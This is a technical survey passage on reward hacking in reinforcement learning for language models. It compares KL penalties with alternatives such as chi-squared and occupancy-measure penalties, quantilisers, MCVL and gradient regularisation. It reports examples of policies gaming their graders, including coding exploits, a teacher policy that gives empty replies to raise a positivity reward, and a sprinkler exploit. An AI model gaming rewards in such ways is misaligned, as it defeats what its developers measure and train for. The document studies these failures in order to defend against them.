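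The bound doesn't cover power laws, which have even heavier tails. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the average of the highest of n errors is about 1.35 times the cube root of n, or 13.5 for 1,000 draws and 135 for a million. The error still grows with n, though far more slowly than in the construction. The bound also applies only to the proxy reward, and by the threshold argument above, a large n would select ordinary responses with huge errors. Best-of-n prevents the proxy reward from growing without limit at a tiny KL divergence, but it doesn't ensure that the selected responses are good.

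In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a reward's tail heavier by keeping each score's sign and raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. This didn't change which responses the reward preferred, so best-of-n would have chosen the same ones in every case. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, its scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The scores were much more stable with penalties based on Rényi divergence.

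### When the error depends on the true reward

Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues point out that over-optimisation shouldn't happen if, as their results suggest, reward models are light-tailed and light-tailed independent errors are harmless. Yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of the true reward.

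They give an example in which the true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The grader scores a response perfectly if its true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and nothing has a heavy tail. But only mediocre responses can have errors, so almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre responses. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses settles at a fixed value instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues put this value at 0. It should be 1, because the selected responses crowd towards the top of the mediocre range.)

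Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that when the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's effect. The two papers may use different standards, since Kwa and colleagues ask whether the true reward grows without limit. Either way, the example is easy to check by hand, and it shows that we can't rely on light tails alone.

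The earlier coding example violates independence even more clearly, because the only response with an error is the exploit, whose true reward is 0. All the rewards in that example are bounded, but the policy's true reward still collapses as the penalty weakens.

### Unfamiliar situations

These bounds all measure distance from the reference policy. That policy usually begins as a model trained to predict human text, and developers trust it partly because they trust the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this model and still not behave like those people.

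Suppose the people a model imitates would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because its training data doesn't rule it out. A policy identical to the model also takes the action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its KL divergence from the people's behavior is infinite.

This uncertainty is greatest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. Their argument goes like this:

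1. Take any hypothesis about the people. A variant of it predicts the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that they will maximise the reward.
2. If the event hasn't happened yet, the training data fit both hypotheses equally well.
3. Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial weight. If the switch takes Δ bits to describe, the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
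4. When the event happens, a policy can follow the variant for a total KL divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats. It pays this once, however long it continues.

If a switch to maximising reward took 20 bits to describe, it would add at most 13.9 nats to the KL divergence. Maximising reward tends to have a short description, so the switch adds little divergence even if no person would ever behave that way.

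More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that a reward-maximising policy with a small KL divergence exists. It doesn't show that training will find one, and nobody can run the ideal predictor, so the researchers also tested a real model. A policy based on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral itself played the student. The policy received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies was. It had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, because a fixed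 penalty either stopped the policy from learning or became negligible once the policy found a high-scoring strategy.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to give empty replies as the teacher. The student then tended to give empty replies too, which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The first few empty replies used much of the budget. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further empty replies, so they added little to the KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it used the same strategy only part of the time.

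Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If one in 22,000 did, a policy that was always silent would have a KL divergence of 10 nats from human behaviour. Rarer silence would make the divergence larger, so the 10-nat policy was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

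If a conversation gets longer but the total KL budget stays the same, the average KL divergence per token falls. But with a budget of 10 nats, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was more common. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average per token is low, so Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total KL divergence.

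The experiment supports most of the argument, but not the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence is simple, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximising this reward. The result is also consistent with the earlier limit on an exploit's probability, which uses the model's own exploit rate. It is a reason to expect that rate to be higher than we would predict from human behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how the people it imitates would act, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, a KL limit measured from this policy is at least as strict as one measured from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this policy for a language model.

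### Distance without direction

Even a perfectly measured KL divergence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study pass/fail graders that accept some wrong answers. They prove that if training follows the exact gradient from the reference policy, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. They also show that the exploit rate can't differ from the reference policy's by more than √(KL/2).

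These limits can be very loose. With p₀ = 20% and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can reach 8 nats. At that point √(KL/2) is 2, which is no limit at all because a probability can't change by more than 1. When the limits are tight enough to matter, they restrict a fall in the exploit rate as much as a rise.

Adjusting β can't fix this. Suppose a grader accepts two groups of answers. In one case, the first group is correct and the second consists of exploits. In the other case, the roles are reversed. The prompts, samples, scores and KL divergence are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these, such as a KL penalty, makes the same updates in both. An update that makes the second group rarer reduces the number of exploits in the first case and the number of correct answers in the second case. Such a method therefore can't guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct answers.

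Although a small KL divergence does not guarantee a good outcome, a KL penalty can still help on a particular task. Li and colleagues found that this requires the reference policy's mix of answers to be better than the one training would otherwise reach.

To do better reliably, a developer needs information about correctness from outside the grader. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the grader, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used the true labels of a random quarter of the accepted answers to counter exploits, 95.2% of answers were correct.

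### Which assumptions current training meets

Pass/fail tests meet the condition that errors be light-tailed, since scores are limited to 0 or 1, but they don't meet the condition that errors be independent of an answer's true quality. Among accepted answers, the grader's error depends entirely on whether the answer is right, because it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With these tests, catastrophic Goodhart can't occur in its extreme form, but ordinary reward hacking can.

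Reward models probably have light tails on ordinary text, though their errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Raw measurements such as speed or profit are the most dangerous, because a broken measurement can be wrong by any amount. GRPO scales rewards within each group, so no response in a group of eight can score more than about 2.6, however large the error. This limits the damage, but it didn't prevent the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

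The weaker premise behind Cohen and colleagues' argument holds for current models, even though none is an ideal Bayesian predictor. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it could still do almost anything that its human sources would never do.

Training also doesn't usually reach the best policy that the theorems describe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on summarisation and safety, using models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-n came close to the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation fell well short. The upper limits still apply to such policies, but the guarantee that true reward will keep rising may not.

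All the upper limits also require the KL divergence to be finite and known. Developers who train without a KL penalty would have to measure the total divergence separately to calculate these limits.

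## Alternatives to the KL penalty

A KL penalty increases only slightly when a rare exploit becomes common, and it penalizes good changes as much as bad ones. Some researchers replace KL divergence with a stricter measure of distance. Others use extra information, such as the reward model's training data, to decide which changes to trust.

### A proxy that stops tracking the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This definition is based on how people choose proxies. For example, a designer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary traffic. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

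In the earlier coding example (an honest solution, a failed attempt and an exploit that also earns a speed bonus), the correlation is 0.993, because the reference policy uses the exploit only once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always exploits earns a true reward of 0, compared with 0.20 for the reference policy, so it counts as reward hacking. The definition excludes milder cases, such as the best policy under a KL penalty of 0.2, which exploits in 5.6% of attempts but earns a true reward of 0.92, more than the reference policy.

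This definition leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Let c be the correlation, and let P and T be the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, each in standard deviations under that policy. Then

T ≥ (1/c) × [ P − √((1 − c²) × χ²) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π − π_ref)² / π_ref. The proof takes two steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The quantity "proxy minus c times true reward" then has mean 0 and variance 1 − c².
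2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't shift the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². So P − cT is at most √((1 − c²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

The table applies the bound to the best policies under three KL penalties in the coding example:

| β | χ² | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
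| 0.1 | 182 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 981 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bound is this tight partly because the example has only three responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the bound itself, which means subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is √(1 − c²) times the proxy's standard deviation. In the example, λ is 0.047, and the policy that maximises this penalised reward produces 97.3% honest solutions and 2.7% exploits. Its true reward is 0.97, which is higher than any KL penalty achieves in this example.

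But the developer has to know c. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. In that case, the proxy and true rewards would agree on every sampled response, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

### Why chi-squared divergence is stricter

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If an exploit's rate rises from q to p and everything else keeps its relative frequency, χ² = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

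Suppose training raises a rare action from 0.1% to 10%:

- KL: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.461 − 0.094 = 0.37 nats
- χ²: 0.099² / (0.001 × 0.999) = 9.8

If the action started at a probability of one in a million instead, the KL divergence would be 1.06 nats, about three times as large, while the χ² divergence would be about 10,000, a thousand times as large. An action's initial rarity therefore gives much more protection under a χ² penalty than under a KL penalty.

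To compare limits fairly, set each one just high enough for honest solutions to go from 20% to 100%:

| Limit | Highest exploit rate, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1.61 nats | 32% | 15% |
| χ² of 4 | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A chi-squared limit also bounds the proxy reward when errors are heavy-tailed, as long as their variance is finite, which a KL limit doesn't.

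A χ² limit also restricts good behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, training under a χ² limit of 4 can raise that rate to only 2%, compared with 23% under the KL limit. A χ² limit suits a developer who mainly wants to make the policy more reliable at what it can already do.

### Comparing visited states instead of actions

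Laidlaw and colleagues also base the penalty on the difference between two policies' occupancy measures, rather than on the usual difference between the actions the policies would choose in the same state. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

Small differences in action can add up. Suppose an agent can take an irreversible wrong turn at any step, and training raises the chance of this from 0.1% to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 300 steps the agent has taken the wrong turn in 95% of runs, compared with 26% under the reference policy. Similarly, in a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

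Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the average divergence between action choices can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever standard divergence the developer uses. Summing the KL divergence over the whole episode, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, avoids the most severe failures, because the distribution of visited states can't shift by more than that total. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, comparing actions and comparing states are equivalent. They can differ for an agent that uses tools, because different actions can lead to the same state and the environment may respond unpredictably.

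The occupancy measures of a realistic task cannot be calculated directly, so the training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a classifier to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. The classifier's log odds estimate the logarithm of the ratio used in the penalty.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. For the language model, a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and one with 70 million was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength they found for each penalty (higher is better):

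| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

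Comparing visited states made a large difference in the insulin and tomato tasks. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty over visited states had the best result, −10.24. For the language model, the improvement from chi-squared was 0.13, which is smaller than the variation between runs with a KL penalty.

These results also rely on optimistic tuning, because picking the best strength requires knowing the true reward. In a later test of the tomato task by Liu and colleagues, ORPO earned less than 1 at every strength that the formula gives for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. The reference policy earned 5.96, and ORPO earned 9.10 with a strength chosen using the true reward.

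### Training for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. For a fixed policy, this worst case has an exact formula. In the earlier notation, the policy maximises

cP − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − P²)

Part of the policy's movement away from the reference policy raised the proxy reward. Subtracting P² removes that part from the room for error, so the guarantee is tighter. In the coding example with β = 0.2, the guaranteed true reward rises from 0.88 to 0.92, which is the actual value.

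They compared this max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and the others use each task's own units:

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
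| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Language model | −1.8 | −0.1 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.4 | 9.1 | 8.2 |

The max-min policy always did better in the worst case, often by a huge factor, but it earned more true reward in only two of the five environments. This is unsurprising, because it guards against possible rewards, most of which aren't the true one. The worst cases also leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Some of ORPO's weakness came from an undertrained classifier, and training the classifier for longer made the policy visit such unfamiliar states less often.

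The max-min policy's performance depends heavily on c, the assumed correlation. In the tomato task, the policy earned 8.24 with c set to 0.4, but only 0.16 with c set to 0.7. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating c from a sample with known true rewards and using the lower end of the confidence interval. This would account for sampling error, but not for an exploit missing from the sample.

### When no penalty strength works

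Sometimes no penalty is both strong enough to discourage an exploit and weak enough to let the policy improve. Suppose the reference policy gets a reward of 10, a better honest policy gets 12 at a distance of 2 from the reference, and an exploit gets 30 at a distance of 5. If the penalty is λ per unit of distance, the honest policy scores higher than the reference policy only when λ is below 1, and higher than the exploit only when λ is above 6 (12 − 2λ > 30 − 5λ).

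Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four grid worlds. For each of ten random seeds, they compared a safe policy, a policy trained on the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. They then asked whether any strength of an ORPO-style penalty ranked the last of these first. The figures are the percentages of seeds for which one did:

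| Way of choosing actions | Divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to e^value | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to e^value | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, with 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best action, with 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable strength existed in only 42 of the 160 cases. The test covers just three policies per seed, so it doesn't rule out some other policy that improves a little without exploiting. The result also seems to conflict with ORPO's success at watering tomatoes, probably because the reference policies differed. Laidlaw and colleagues made theirs by training on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so a very good policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had learned in a version of the task without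 the exploit.

MCVL tests new experiences before the agent learns from them, instead of limiting the agent's distance from a reference policy. When an experience has a surprising reward, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and future value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. Suppose the agent has learned to push a box upwards and then discovers a button that gives 5 points but tends to send the box down. The copy that learns from the button pushes the box up less, so it scores lower and MCVL discards the experience.

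MCVL performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks. It needs initial data without exploits, and it made the robot training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. A simpler method, which kept using the reward model learned from the initial data, did as well in five of the seven tasks. Neither method would help with the boat race, because the agent would learn from the start that hitting targets is valuable.

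### Sampling from the best fraction

Laidlaw and colleagues mention another alternative, the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. It ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference policy. For f = 0.1, a developer can approximate this by drawing 1,000 responses from the reference policy, keeping the 100 highest-scoring and choosing one at random.

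No response becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. For any harm C(y) that is never negative, it follows that

E[C] = Σ π(y) C(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y) / f) C(y) = (expected harm under the reference policy) / f

The proof holds regardless of what the harm is or how large the grader's errors are. If the reference policy deletes a user's files once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 deletes them at most once in 100,000 attempts.

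In the coding example, a quantiliser with f = 0.2 produces 99.5% honest solutions and 0.5% exploits. Its KL divergence is ln(1/f) = 1.61 nats, about the same as that of the policy trained with the KL penalty, which produced 5.6% exploits. With f = 0.01, the quantiliser's exploit rate rises to 10%, and with f = 0.001, every solution is an exploit.

Quantilising also limits performance. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 can solve it at most 1% of the time. For normally distributed scores, the best 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the best 1% average 2.67, so moving from f = 0.1 to f = 0.01 gains 0.9 standard deviations but multiplies the possible harm by ten. The quantiliser with f = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy, and a policy trained under a KL limit of that size could average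 3.03 standard deviations above the mean.

The guarantee also depends on ranking whole attempts. If an agent quantilises each of ten actions separately with f = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely. A quantiliser also gives little protection against an exploit that the reference policy already uses often. If the reference policy uses the exploit in 10% of attempts, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 can use it in every attempt.

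### Penalising steep gradients

Distance alone can't distinguish an exploit from a good answer, as Moya and colleagues proved for KL divergence. Three methods for language models therefore check for signs that a score is unreliable.

Ackermann and colleagues, who studied resets of the reference policy, also developed gradient regularisation. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the steepness of the proxy reward:

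E[r(y)] − γ ‖∇J‖²

Here ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength. Calculating the slope of ‖∇J‖² exactly would take a lot of computation, so it is estimated by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the size of the move.

Suppose the proxy reward has two peaks, and the sharper one has 100 times the curvature of the other. At the same small distance from the top, the sharper peak's gradient is 100 times as large, so its squared-gradient penalty is 10,000 times as large. The penalty therefore steers training towards the flatter peak, although it is zero at the exact top of both peaks.

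Sharp peaks are suspicious because a grader that gives two nearly identical responses very different scores has probably scored one of them wrongly. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. Neither assumption holds exactly for text, where one wrong character can break a program. The method may also miss exploits that work in many slightly different ways, because the proxy reward could be nearly flat across those variations. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show whether the method avoids flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

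In one experiment, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with a slightly larger model as the judge. Without gradient regularisation, the policy learned to exploit the judge, and its true reward collapsed as the gradient grew. With regularisation, the true reward kept improving. They report that the method also beat a KL penalty in experiments with reward models, as judged by GPT. They also report that it stopped a policy from concentrating on answer format when a program checked the mathematics.

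### Discounting scores that could easily flip

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change for training to make a response less likely instead of more likely, or vice versa. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses for which a small change would be enough.

Most reward models turn a response into a list of numbers, its features h, and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. If only these weights can change, the smallest change that reverses the decision is

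Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the response's advantage (its score minus the group average) and h̄ is the group's average features. The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error that the developer wants to guard against.

For example, two responses might both score 0.5 above average, with ε = 0.1. If the first response's features are at a distance of 1 from the group average, Δ is 0.5 and its advantage falls to 0.4. If the second's are at a distance of 10, Δ is 0.05 and its advantage falls to −0.5, so training makes that response less likely. The method therefore discourages responses that have very unusual reward-model features but score only moderately better than the rest.

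Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and general instructions, with a larger reward model as the judge. In most settings, it had a higher win rate than ordinary training, an ensemble of reward models and two other defences. The method needs only one reward model and none of that model's training data.

The method assumes that reward hacking mostly comes from decisions with the wrong sign, and that small errors in the final weights are a good model of how those decisions arise. If the features make an exploit look like a good answer, its score can be both wrong and stable. The formula also has no direct equivalent for a test suite, which has no features or weights.

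### Staying where the reward model has data

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, which sometimes differ from the reference policy's responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the policy to responses that resemble the training data.

One alternative to the KL penalty trains a single model both to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if it has a non-zero probability of coming next. When the algorithm estimates the future reward from choosing a token, it keeps the estimate if the token is supported and otherwise replaces it with the lowest possible value.

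Suppose a policy can choose between a supported token worth 2, another supported token worth 1 and an unsupported token with an estimated value of 5. The method rules out the unsupported token and moves the policy towards the token worth 2. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't discourage this move, even if the reference policy almost never used that token. Dai and colleagues prove that, in theory, repeated updates keep improving the policy until it is the best one, according to the reward model, that uses only supported tokens.

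To check whether support predicts reliability, they compared the proxy's preferences with those of a stronger gold model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the response from training contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing, when it contained at least one unsupported token. In their experiments, the method prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tried, though SignCert-PO later beat it and other defences in most settings.

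The main assumption is that the proxy's errors come from unfamiliar text. But the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and a policy can exploit those errors too. For example, it can add needless length or flattery using only ordinary words. A real language model also gives every token some probability, so a practical version needs a cut-off above zero. A cut-off that is too high would exclude good but unusual answers.
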